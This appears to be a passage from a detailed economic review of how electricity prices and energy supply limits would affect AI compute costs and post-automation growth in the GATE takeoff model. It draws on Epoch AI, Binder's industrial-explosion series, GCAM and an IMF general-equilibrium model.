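Consider a $40,000 chip in a facility that uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip and pays eight cents per kilowatt-hour:

$40,000 × (0.30 + 0.05) = $14,000 a year for the chip

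1.4 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $1,000 a year for electricity

Electricity is about 7% of the cost of compute, so doubling its price raises that cost by about 7%. An industry whose compute grows 2.6-fold a year would recover the lost compute in less than a month. Electricity would have to cost $1.14 per kilowatt-hour, 14 times the assumed price, to match the cost of the chip. At *GATE*'s lower chip price of $30,000, electricity's share would be 8.5%.

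To add the cost of electricity to GATE, a modeller would subtract each year's bill from output before the planner divides up the rest. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, running 30 gigawatts all year costs $21 billion, or 0.02% of world output. Even $25 trillion of chips bought at list price, which would need 1.1 terawatts, would use about $770 billion of electricity a year, or 0.7% of world output.

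Electricity's share would usually be smaller in GATE than in this example, because the model implies a higher cost of capital. The planner requires a higher return when consumption is growing quickly, since an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are much richer. With the default settings, consumption growth of 20% a year raises the required return from 5% to 34%, which cuts electricity's share to under 4%.

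Owners also lose money when new hardware gets cheaper. The GATE paper describes the 30% depreciation rate as covering obsolescence, but the rate comes from failure records for the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer. Counting GATE's 27.5% yearly hardware improvement as a further loss would by itself also lower the share to about 4%.

### Published estimates

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt US data centre filled with Nvidia GB200 servers costs a total of $8.5 billion a year. Epoch assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of computing capacity, and a 14% overhead for cooling and other losses. These inputs imply an annual electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

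The close match with the single-chip example is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI counts 24% of the servers' price as a yearly cost, instead of 35%, but it also includes the building, networking, staff and taxes. If the equipment lasted three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall to 4.5%. If it lasted seven, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 8%.

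Electricity's share is slightly lower when measured against rental prices. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a market price of $2.40 an hour for an H100 and a design load of 1.31 kilowatts per chip. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about ten cents an hour, or 4% of the rent. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, doubling the price of power also reduced the data centre's value by about 4%.

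Litowitz and colleagues estimate that electricity for AI in the US could cost about $23 billion in 2028, assuming a price of seven cents per kilowatt-hour and demand at the top of the projected range. That is small compared with the almost $1 trillion spent on data centres worldwide in 2026.

### When the share grows

Electricity's cost relative to the chip's depends on three quantities:

electricity cost ÷ capital cost is proportional to (electricity price × H) ÷ chip energy efficiency

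If the tariff stays the same, electricity's share of the cost of computation grows only when the price of chips per operation falls faster than the energy used per operation. Under GATE's starting assumptions the share would shrink, because hardware efficiency, H, initially improves by 27.5% a year, or 32% with continuous compounding, while Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

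Most of the historical evidence suggests the reverse. An older Epoch AI analysis of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years and operations per joule every 3.0 years. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, so they miss much of the gain from the specialised circuits in newer chips. But the latest generation shows the same pattern, as the GB200 improved on the H100 by 76% per dollar and only about 47% per watt.

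The table projects the single-chip example ten years ahead under several combinations of trends. It assumes a constant tariff and constant rates of improvement.

| Trends | Yearly gain in operations per dollar | Yearly gain in operations per joule | Electricity's share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's initial hardware progress, observed chip efficiency | 32% | 40% | 4% |
| Epoch AI's 2010–2023 trends | 39% | 26% | 16% |
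| Price trend since 2023, observed chip efficiency | 49% | 40% | 12% |
| Price trend since 2023, slower efficiency gain for whole clusters | 49% | 26% | 27% |

Electricity's share is therefore more likely to rise than GATE's starting values suggest, but it would probably stay well below half for a decade. Even in the last row, it would take about 16 years to reach 50%.

GATE's long-run ceiling on hardware efficiency assumes that electricity is the whole cost of compute. This can be consistent with the model's early years, because electricity's share could shrink while energy efficiency improves quickly, then grow once chips approach their physical limit and only their purchase price can keep falling.

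The ceiling shows how much GATE's hardware progress depends on energy efficiency, which the model doesn't track. Applying the same formula to the H100's current efficiency and electricity at ten cents gives about 5 × 10^18 operations per year per dollar, only five times the model's starting value. Any improvement beyond that requires more efficient chips or cheaper electricity.

### Entering an electricity price in GATE

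The ceiling, H max, is the one setting in GATE where a user can enter an electricity price. If the modellers' other assumptions stay the same, their rounded figures reduce to a simple rule:

H max ≈ 10^21 ÷ electricity price in dollars per kilowatt-hour

The default of 10^23 therefore corresponds to an electricity price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, and the lowest value GATE permits, 10^21, corresponds to one dollar. At today's price of ten cents, hardware progress is a sixth slower than under the default once H has grown a hundredfold, to 10^20.

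The next table gives the time H takes to reach 10^20 at each price. The figures come from solving GATE's hardware equation separately, with a constant research budget, not from running the full model.

| Electricity price in the ceiling | H max | Hardware progress at H = 10^20, relative to no ceiling | Years to reach 10^20 with the initial research budget | Years with a thousandfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
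| $0.01 | 10^23 | 60% | 26 | 9.9 |
| $0.10 | 10^22 | 50% | 28 | 10.8 |
| $1 | 10^21 | 33% | 34 | 13.0 |

Raising the electricity price to ten times its default increases the time needed for a hundredfold hardware improvement by about 9%, which is less than a year if research spending is high. Full automation should be delayed by less, because software and investment also contribute to effective compute.

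This test measures only a small part of what expensive electricity would do. Changing H max slows future hardware research but doesn't make any chip more expensive to run, and it has no effect at the start of the simulation, when AI developers would already be paying the higher price. It also leaves out chip designers, who would probably put more effort into saving energy if electricity cost more. To study the tariff properly, a user has to add the electricity bill to the budget.

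### The tariff and the scarcity price

The tariff is what a utility charges for a kilowatt-hour, while the scarcity price is what one more kilowatt-hour is worth to a buyer when supply is fixed. The two are close when anyone can buy more electricity at the tariff, but can differ widely in a shortage.

Suppose the chip in the example sits idle for lack of power. It still costs its owner $14,000 a year, and in a competitive market it would rent for about $15,000 a year if it could run. The owner would therefore pay up to $15,000 for a year's electricity, or $1.22 per kilowatt-hour, which is 15 times the tariff. With the rental price and power draw that Newkirk and colleagues use, the owner would pay up to $1.83. Electricity's share of the cost, 7% at the tariff, could rise until the power supplier captured all the rental income.

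A version of GATE with a power ceiling could calculate the scarcity price directly. When the ceiling binds, the solver can compute how much one extra watt would add to the planner's objective, which economists call a shadow price. If the shadow price were close to the tariff, the ceiling would have little effect.

Electricity tariffs don't reflect how much buyers would pay for more power, because utilities mostly ration new connections by making customers wait. Litowitz and colleagues attribute US industrial prices of seven to eight cents per kilowatt-hour to a century of regulation, which keeps prices below the full social cost of generating the power. According to Works in Progress, the main US problem is delivery, so electricity can be cheap on average while a large connection at a particular site is very valuable.

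Wholesale prices respond more quickly. Ostrovsky reports that they rose by 76% in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, although some observers blame flawed demand forecasts. If the tariff rose by the full 76%, the cost of compute in the single-chip example would rise by only 5%.

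Prices would have to rise much further to limit AI's demand. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, changing how strongly users respond to price changed AI's electricity demand by at most 5%, while a stronger response to income raised mid-century demand by about 150%. The model does not simulate a takeoff, but the result suggests that in an economy growing as fast as GATE's, rising incomes could easily add more demand than a higher electricity price would remove.

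### Why a small share can be misleading

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out the standard reason economists expect an input with a small share of cost to have a small effect on output. A firm that minimises costs buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much output as the last dollar spent on any other. Under constant returns to scale, an input's share of cost then equals its elasticity, the percentage change in output from a 1% change in that input. If electricity is 7% of the cost of compute, losing 1% of the electricity should reduce compute by 0.07%.

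This rule applies to small changes when firms can buy as much of every input as they want. It is of little use for predicting the effect of a large shortage, which depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when firms must use inputs in fixed proportions.

In the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, the loss of compute depends on how easily other inputs can replace electricity. Suppose electricity starts at 7% of the cost and its supply falls by 30%. Compute falls by 2.5% if the elasticity is 1 and by 3% if it is 0.444, so moderately poor substitution makes little difference. The loss rises to 10% at an elasticity of 0.1, 26% at 0.02 and the full 30% at zero.

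For installed chips, the elasticity is probably close to zero, because buying more chips cannot make up for missing power. It is higher over several years, since operators can replace old chips with ones that use less energy per operation. The small cost share is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a sudden shortage, but a better guide to those of a gradual rise in price.

Research on whole economies doesn't give modellers a single elasticity to use. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) tested values from 0.02 to 1.25. Its estimate of how much energy-saving technology had improved grew tenfold when the elasticity rose from 0.444 to 0.95, and other values could reverse the direction of change.

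*Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026) simulated an ambitious path for carbon prices to 2040. Output followed a stable path when firms could easily switch between energy sources, but contracted strongly, after a delay, when they could not. The elasticity of substitution between energy sources can't be used to represent the relationship between chips and power. But the simulations do show that a higher energy price can reduce output much more when substitution is limited.

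### Paying for private generation

The main reply, from Ostrovsky, is that companies that can afford the chips can also pay for their own generators, so they don't have to accept a fixed supply. Newkirk and colleagues test a version of this argument by comparing the cost of four power sources for US data centres: a grid connection, on-site gas turbines, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. One solar design converts the power to alternating current, and the other keeps it as direct current, which requires less equipment and loses less power.

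Grid power is usually the cheapest option when only the cost of electricity is counted. For a site with 100,000 H100s in West Texas, the direct-current solar system costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, several times a typical industrial tariff. But Newkirk and colleagues also add the value of the computing lost while the site waits for power, at $2.40 per chip-hour. They assume that a solar system takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state. Direct-current solar is then the cheapest option in 85% of US locations. If gas plants could start within three years, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%.

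In the single-chip example, paying $0.27 per kilowatt-hour instead of $0.08 raises the cost of compute by 16%, or about $2,300 per chip each year. Starting a year earlier provides computing worth $21,000 at the rental price, enough to cover the extra cost of electricity for about nine years.

The method probably overstates the value of speed, because it counts every chip as idle from the first day of construction. A developer who expects a long wait can buy the chips later and get better ones. Still, in the median location solar beats the grid as long as a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, so the result doesn't depend on the full $2.40.

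Solar costs also depend on location, because the system must keep supplying power through the worst run of cloudy days. Two sites in Colorado and northern California had costs of $0.21 and $0.61, despite nearly the same annual sunshine. At $0.61, compute in the example would cost 43% more than at the eight-cent tariff. Operators could save money by accepting some interruptions. Newkirk and colleagues found that the value of compute usually justified raising availability from 90% to 99%, but never to 99.9%.

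These results support the reply for a single company that can get the equipment, but they don't show that the whole industry could do the same at GATE's pace. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports waits of up to about seven years for gas turbines. According to the newsletter ruima, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company is now short of power rather than chips, so even one of the world's richest buyers has not been able to fix the shortage immediately by spending more.

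High prices should eventually encourage manufacturers and power companies to expand. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) explain in *AI for AI* why this expansion may be too slow to keep electricity prices stable. Demand forecasts are uncertain, projects can fail, and investors who build too much capacity drive down the price they receive for their own power. An AI developer can reduce that risk by signing a long contract or owning the plant, but it then bears the loss if demand for AI is lower than expected.

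## Energy limits on output growth after full automation

Until AI can do every task, its energy demand comes mostly from data centres. After that, energy use across the whole economy matters, because digital workers need factories, vehicles and robots to turn their labour into goods. GATE's production function leaves out this wider energy use unless the user gives its fixed factor, F, a positive weight.

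### Growth in GATE once AI can do everything

After full automation, extra compute adds workers to every task, so effective labour grows in proportion to effective compute. With F's weight, μ, at its default of zero, the exponents on effective labour and capital are 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output. If the planner keeps investing the same share of output, investment doubles too, and both stocks can keep growing at the same percentage rate. Economists call this AK growth. Adjustment costs slow it but don't end it, because they depend on the size of an expansion relative to the existing stock. *GATE* notes that models of this kind often predict a plateau after full automation, meaning that the growth rate stops rising while output keeps growing.

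With a positive μ, the exponents on labour and capital add up to only 1 − μ. Each doubling of the two stocks then yields less than a doubling of output, while the cost of replacing worn-out chips and machines doubles in full. Suppose output is growing by 30% a year when hardware and software reach their ceilings, the planner invests a constant share of output, and 20% of the combined stock of compute and capital wears out each year. These assumptions are simpler than GATE's, but they allow an exact solution:

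- If μ is 0.1, growth falls to 15% after about 15 years, and output eventually levels off at roughly 3,300 times its starting level.
- If μ is 0.3, the maximum GATE allows, growth falls to 15% in less than five years, and output levels off at about 12 times its starting level.

Better technology can postpone this. While hardware efficiency, H, and software efficiency, S, are still improving, the production function has a steady growth rate:

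growth of output = ((0.65 − μ) ÷ μ) × (growth of H + growth of S)

If H and S together improve by 2% a year, output can grow by 11% a year when μ is 0.1 and by 2.3% a year when μ is 0.3. In GATE, H and S both improve more slowly as they approach their ceilings, so output growth slows too.

### When other inputs are poor substitutes for energy

F is a generous way to represent energy. The formula that contains it, known as Cobb-Douglas, lets labour and capital replace a scarce input without limit. A function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, can make replacement harder:

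output = (0.95 × (other inputs)^r + 0.05 × (energy)^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here energy starts at 5% of costs, and output and both inputs start at 1. If σ is 0.5 and the energy supply never grows, output can rise at most 20-fold, however much compute and capital the economy adds. If σ is 0.2, the maximum is about twofold.

In the strictest case, σ is zero and every unit of output needs a fixed amount of energy:

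output = the smaller of (what labour and capital could produce) and (energy × energy productivity)

Energy productivity is output per unit of energy. When energy is the tighter limit, output grows only as fast as the product of energy supply and energy productivity. For output to grow by 30% a year while energy productivity improves by 2% a year, the energy supply has to grow by about 27% a year.

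The table compares these cases when the energy supply grows by 5% a year and energy productivity improves only through substitution, with the same saving and depreciation assumptions as before. Growth starts at 30% in every row except the last, where energy limits it to 5% from the beginning.

| Elasticity between energy and other inputs | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years | Growth rate after 20 years |
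|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 11 times | 84 times | 21% |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 22 times | 8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 times | 5.5 times | 5% |
| 0 (strict proportions) | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 5% |

In every row, growth eventually falls to 5%, the growth rate of the energy supply. Easier substitution delays this, and with Cobb-Douglas growth is still about 10% after 85 years.

The first row also requires the economy to get 31 times as much output from each unit of energy after 20 years, without any energy-saving inventions. This is physically doubtful for the economy as a whole and impossible for basic materials. Damon Binder, a physicist at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Other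 parts of the economy have more room to improve, since a better design or medical diagnosis can be worth far more without using more energy. An elasticity well below 1 therefore seems the most reasonable choice for the whole economy, with strict proportions as a stress test for heavy industry.

### How far away the physical limits are

GATE's growth eventually ends, even when μ is zero, because the heat limit, C_L, caps usable compute. Once compute stops growing, only ordinary capital can expand, and its returns diminish quickly because its exponent is 0.35.

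At the default limit, with software at its ceiling, the economy has 2 × 10^42 effective operations a year. Spread evenly over all tasks, that is enough for about 4 × 10^19 digital workers, or roughly 11 billion for every person in today's labour force. Capital would grow to match, so output would level off at around ten billion times its present level. Reaching that level would take 88 years at 30% annual growth.

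GATE models energy use only for computing, so its heat limit applies only to computing and is almost no guide to how much a physical economy could produce. If output still needed as much energy per dollar as it does today, an economy ten billion times larger would use about a million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth provides.

The next table shows how soon an economy growing by 30% a year would reach various energy limits. In the third column, energy use grows as fast as output. In the fourth, energy productivity improves by 5% a year.

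| Limit | Energy relative to today | Years at constant energy productivity | Years with 5% annual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy allowed by GATE's heat limit | 100 times | 18 | 22 |
| Solar panels on all land | 330 times | 22 | 27 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 times | 35 | 42 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion times | 117 | 143 |

The land figure comes from Binder's estimate that solar panels covering all land could supply 6 million gigawatts, compared with about 18,000 gigawatts of energy use today. The last two rows use the sunlight and energy figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*.

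Energy limits on Earth would end 30% annual growth within a few decades, but they would not prevent it from starting. This distinction is central to "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on GATE.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by more than 30%. A single such year meets this definition, so distant limits are much less relevant.

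Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, one of which is that fundamental physics restricts growth. They agree that it eventually must, but think it "very unlikely" to block explosive growth this century. They say that people who appeal to such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. They calculate that people use about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth, and estimate that computers on Earth could perform 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 virtual workers.

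Conventional chips at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated would need almost 40% of all the sunlight reaching the Earth to perform 10^40 operations a year. GATE's later default is fifty times lower. But even a far lower computing estimate would leave room for decades of rapid growth, so the objection still fails.

Erdil and Besiroglu give more weight to a second objection, that land, energy or capital might become a bottleneck long before physical limits do. They point out that only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and estimate that energy use could grow a thousandfold. This conflicts with their own figure of 0.01%, which implies a ten-thousandfold increase. The figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* support the larger number. Erdil and Besiroglu treat land as the tighter constraint and conclude that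 output could grow about a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency, enough for explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less.

They also use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck over that time, the slowdown in population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth accelerates tenfold. They put the actual probability substantially lower and call this objection "unlikely" to succeed. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

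Electricity does appear in one of their arguments in favour. In a simple model with constant technology, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The estimated cost is $15,000, so an economy that saves 20% of its output would pass the threshold. The estimate includes $30,000 of energy for each H100 chip over three years, about 20 times the cost of the electricity the chip itself would use at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. The argument would clearly hold even if electricity were expensive. But it assumes that unlimited electricity is available at that price, so it doesn't address a shortage.

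Erdil and Besiroglu's review shows convincingly that the Earth has enough energy for explosive growth to begin. They say less about how quickly people or machines could build the equipment to capture it. For capital in general, they cite China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, which they think AI could help achieve.

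### How fast an economy can reproduce itself

Binder's series addresses this question directly. Once machines do all the work, the economy can grow only as fast as its factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, calculates the maximum rate from US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. The calculation rests on a balance that has to hold for every product:

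output = materials used in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock

The von Neumann growth rate is the highest growth rate at which all industries can satisfy this equation together. It assumes that the economy reinvests everything and has already shifted towards the industries that matter most for expansion, such as machinery and metals. Binder estimates that the United States would need several years to make that shift.

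In the first part of the series, technology stays as it is today except that robots and computers replace all workers. With factories running at emergency capacity, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year and double in 1.2 years. Allowing for consumption lengthens the doubling time to about 2.2 years. Binder's shorter essay on the same work, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers), describes the result as physical output doubling roughly every year instead of every few decades.

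These recipes have fixed proportions, so a factory can't replace electricity with extra machines. Output still grows quickly because the economy can build more power stations. Fixed proportions are therefore much less restrictive when people can produce energy than when its supply grows by only 5% a year.

Part 4 identifies the slowest industries. For each one, Binder calculates a payback time, which is how long its capital must run to produce enough output to replace itself, including all the inputs that other industries use along the way. No economy that depends on the industry can grow faster than 1 ÷ payback time. The calculation builds on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026), which removed equipment and services that exist only for human workers, such as office space. In the electrified version, electricity replaces fossil fuels, and large solar plants generate all of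 it.

| Industry | Payback time today | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year (doubles in 7 months)** | **0.48 a year (doubles in 17 months)** |

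Switching to solar power cuts the maximum growth rate by more than half, and electricity generation becomes by far the slowest industry. Free energy would raise today's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5, because the industries that make machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Staying with fossil fuels is faster but can't last. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Natural gas would become a serious constraint at eight to ten times the present size. Coal is plentiful, but relying on it would cause catastrophic warming.

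A growth rate of 0.48 is equivalent to 62% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth. The margin nearly disappears once people consume part of what the economy produces. In the standard model of saving that GATE uses, the planner's preferred growth rate is

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) ÷ aversion to unequal consumption over time

With GATE's defaults of 5% for the discount rate and 1.45 for the aversion parameter, the solar economy would grow at a continuous rate of 0.30, or 35% a year. In Part 1, construction delays and more difficult mining reduced the maximum rate by a quarter. A similar reduction here would lower growth to about 24%. Binder warns that adding batteries to a solar grid also lowers the growth rate substantially. Growth with today's solar technology would therefore be near the threshold for explosive growth and could fall on either side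 of it.

Better technology could loosen the energy limit on growth. Most of a present-day solar panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder sketches a thin plastic panel designed to last one year, together with iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. In about ten days, this system would generate as much energy as it took to make. After accounting for factories and supply-chain delays, Binder finds that the system could double in size every 16 days.

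That figure is an upper bound on how fast energy production could expand, and Binder doesn't present it as a forecast for the economy. The panels need a type of solar cell that no one has produced on a large scale, and researchers have tested a key battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100,000 gigawatts, less than six times the world's current energy use, although substitutes may exist. Binder also acknowledges that complex products such as chips and robots could be harder to scale than energy. When a reader of Part 1 made the same point about advanced chips, Binder replied that they make up too small a share of the capital to hold back growth, but had not studied them in detail.

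Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, but the input-output method is still the best available test of an energy limit in a model like GATE, because it measures how quickly the energy supply could grow if everyone involved wanted it to.

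### Exponential demand and a finite planet

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, approaches the problem from the other side. It assumes that energy demand grows at a constant rate and calculates when demand reaches each physical limit. For a limit on the rate of energy use, such as sunlight, the formula is:

years until the limit = ln(limit ÷ present energy use) ÷ growth rate

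Nachtrieb and Smith start from present energy use of 633 exajoules (633 × 10^18 joules) a year. If demand grew 3% a year, it would take about 300 years to match all the sunlight reaching the Earth. At 15%, their figure for the growth of AI's electricity use, it would take 60 years.

Fuel would last longer than that. They estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for fusion reactors, contains over 20 million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. Their formula implies this fuel would last almost 150 years at 15% growth, but the waste heat from using it would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after a little over 60 years. Solar power largely avoids this problem because the Earth would absorb most of the sunlight anyway.

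These dates depend on the logarithm of each limit, so errors in a limit's size change them little. Doubling the available sunlight would add less than five years at 15% growth. The growth rate matters much more, and the paper's assumptions about it are weak. It applies 15% growth to all energy use, even though the trend comes from data centres, which used only about 1.5 exajoules of electricity in 2024. Starting from that figure would delay reaching the sunlight limit by 40 years, to about a century from now.

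Boiling is also far too high a threshold for waste heat. Even at GATE's limit of 1% of what the Earth radiates, waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.7°C before climate feedbacks. At 15% annual growth, total energy use would reach this level in about 30 years.

Even 15% growth for a century is an assumption. The paper is useful for working out when growth must stop, but it doesn't model what people would do with the energy or whether they could afford it, so it can't show whether the growth would happen.

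### Why GATE holds general productivity constant

The discussion so far has assumed that technology outside computing doesn't improve. But AI that could do every task could also do research in every field, which would raise general productivity, A. GATE leaves this out, largely for reasons related to energy.

Erdil and Besiroglu set out the mathematics. Research raises A, but new ideas become harder to find as A grows. Growth accelerates if

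returns to labour and capital together + returns to research > 1

Estimates from US data put the returns to research at about 0.32, so growth accelerates if the returns to labour and capital exceed 0.68. In GATE those returns are 1 − μ, where μ is the weight of the fixed factor F. They equal 1 by default and 0.7 when F has its maximum weight, which is still just high enough for growth to accelerate.

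This kind of acceleration is hyperbolic, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose growth starts at 30% a year and the growth rate itself rises by about 7% each time output doubles, so that 30% becomes 32%. Output would become infinite after 38 years. No real economy could do this, and a planner can't sensibly choose how much to save on the way to infinite consumption.

The modellers therefore kept productivity (A) constant, since letting it rise would probably have required adding limits on energy, heat and raw materials. *GATE* acknowledges that leaving out wider productivity growth might make its economic estimates too conservative. Leaving out energy pushes the estimates up, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

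Anyone who adds productivity growth to GATE should therefore also add energy. An elasticity well below 1, with an energy supply that the planner can expand only at a limited rate, would work better than raising μ. Binder's 0.48 a year is a reasonable first estimate of that limit for an automated economy running on today's solar technology. The limit would be much lower before full automation, because people would still have to build the power stations.

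## Energy-system models that include AI

To add electricity to GATE, a modeller needs to know how quickly supply can grow and how its price would respond. Energy-system models calculate both because they represent power stations, fuels and competing customers in detail. Several now include AI as a customer. Most of these take AI's growth from outside forecasts or simple rules, so they cannot predict a takeoff, but they can help test whether a takeoff model's electricity demand is realistic.

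### An AI sector in GCAM

The Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM) simulates energy, land use and emissions in 32 regions, and its earliest versions date from the 1980s. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Doyi Kim and three colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology added an AI computing sector for the United States. Its electricity use follows from one equation:

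electricity demand = AI service output × energy per operation

Service output is the number of operations AI performs in a year, which GCAM calculates from income and the price of AI services. Energy per operation covers the whole data centre, including cooling and storage, and the modellers choose how it changes over time. AI competes with other users for electricity, and GCAM calculates which power stations supply that electricity and what they emit.

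The baseline holds energy per operation constant. AI's electricity demand reaches about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly 10% of US electricity use. In the "Slow" scenario, efficiency improves by 180% per decade (11% a year), which reduces demand moderately. In the "Rapid" scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years (34% a year) until 2035. Demand then falls so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test.

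Yet 34% is within the range of 26% to 40% a year that Epoch AI uses for real clusters and chips, so the implausible result suggests that AI services grow too slowly in the model. Because energy per operation is fixed in the baseline, service output grows only as fast as electricity use, doubling between 2030 and 2050. By comparison, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in one year.

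The income elasticity is the percentage increase in demand for AI services when income rises by 1%. Kim and colleagues obtained the 150% increase in mid-century electricity demand by raising this elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5. But their review of comparable services supports values of 1.6 to 2.0, with 2.5 for aggressive adoption, so the largest effect comes from a value above the range they justify.

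Changing the price elasticity from −0.7 to −0.2 or −1.2 had little effect, but this result depends on the small price changes in the simulation. With a constant elasticity, a 5% difference in demand implies that the price of AI services changed by only about 10%. If a shortage raised that price tenfold, an elasticity of −0.7 would reduce demand by 80%.

This sector's units need to be checked before it is used with GATE. Kim and colleagues obtained from published sources a 2023 energy use of 3.85 × 10^-5 exajoules per 10^24 operations. They doubled this figure in every scenario so that total electricity use would match observed statistics. Doubling corrects the total but cannot show whether the original error was in the number of operations or the energy used per operation.

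The doubled figure equals 7.7 × 10^-11 joules per operation, about 55 times what an H100 facility uses. Part of the gap may come from different kinds of arithmetic, since one of the sources covers the Top500 supercomputers, which are ranked by their speed on 64-bit calculations. Without a correction, the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would appear in GCAM as more than 1,600 gigawatts, half the world's electricity output.

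Whether expensive energy slows the rest of the economy in GCAM depends on the version. According to JGCRI's *GCAM v8.2 Documentation*, economic output before version 7 was an outside input that energy prices and quantities normally did not affect. Since version 7, labour, capital and energy together produce output, and energy projects compete with other investment for savings. Kim and colleagues do not say which version they used. In either case, their AI sector consumes electricity without making anyone more productive, so it cannot generate the extra income that pays for more computing in GATE.

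### The IMF's global model

*Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses a computable general equilibrium model, which represents whole economies as linked markets and finds the prices at which supply equals demand in all of them. The IMF's version covers 25 regions, 36 sectors and eight ways of generating electricity, and runs to 2030.

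Bogmans and colleagues started with forecasts that data centres' power demand would grow by 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. They then raised productivity in their model's information technology sector until the sector's electricity use matched those forecasts. The table compares the results for 2030 with a baseline that has no AI boom, assuming current energy policies.

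| Change in 2030 | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | +8% (525 TWh) | +3% (145 TWh) | +2% (237 TWh) |
| Electricity price | +0.9% | +0.45% | +0.35% |
| Electricity price if supply responds slowly | +8.6% | +3.6% | +5.3% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | +5.5% | +3.7% | +1.2% |

The paper's detailed results show the 0.9% price rise under current policies, but its introduction attributes the rise to a scenario with renewable-energy subsidies. Global emissions rise by 1.2% in 2030, and by a total of 1.7 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2030. Subsidies for solar and wind reduce that total to 1.3 billion tonnes.

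In the slow-supply case, solar and wind grow no faster than their average over the previous five years, and investment in the grid stays at its baseline level. Bogmans and colleagues found that the grid restriction matters more than the limit on solar and wind. AI still expands, but it takes electricity from other users. Growth in US energy-intensive manufacturing falls by 0.3 percentage points a year, and overall US growth falls by 0.1 points. A power ceiling in GATE would instead restrict AI itself. In the IMF model, every new power station connects to the grid, so the model leaves out the on-site generators that many developers now buy.

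The AI boom adds half a percentage point to annual world growth between 2025 and 2030. This estimate is a weak check on GATE's growth figures because the electricity forecast determines the productivity gain. A higher forecast for power demand would make AI look more productive, even if inefficient chips caused the extra demand.

The price results are more useful. Electricity is about 7% of the cost of compute, so even the 8.6% increase in electricity prices would make computing less than 1% more expensive. But the extra supply in the three regions averages only about 104 gigawatts. At list price, about five weeks of spending at $25 trillion a year would buy enough chips to use that much power. Even with GATE's adjustment costs, a planner that started with 30 gigawatts of chips would add that much demand within two years, so the IMF's prices apply only to the very beginning of such a buildout.

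### Models with other feedbacks

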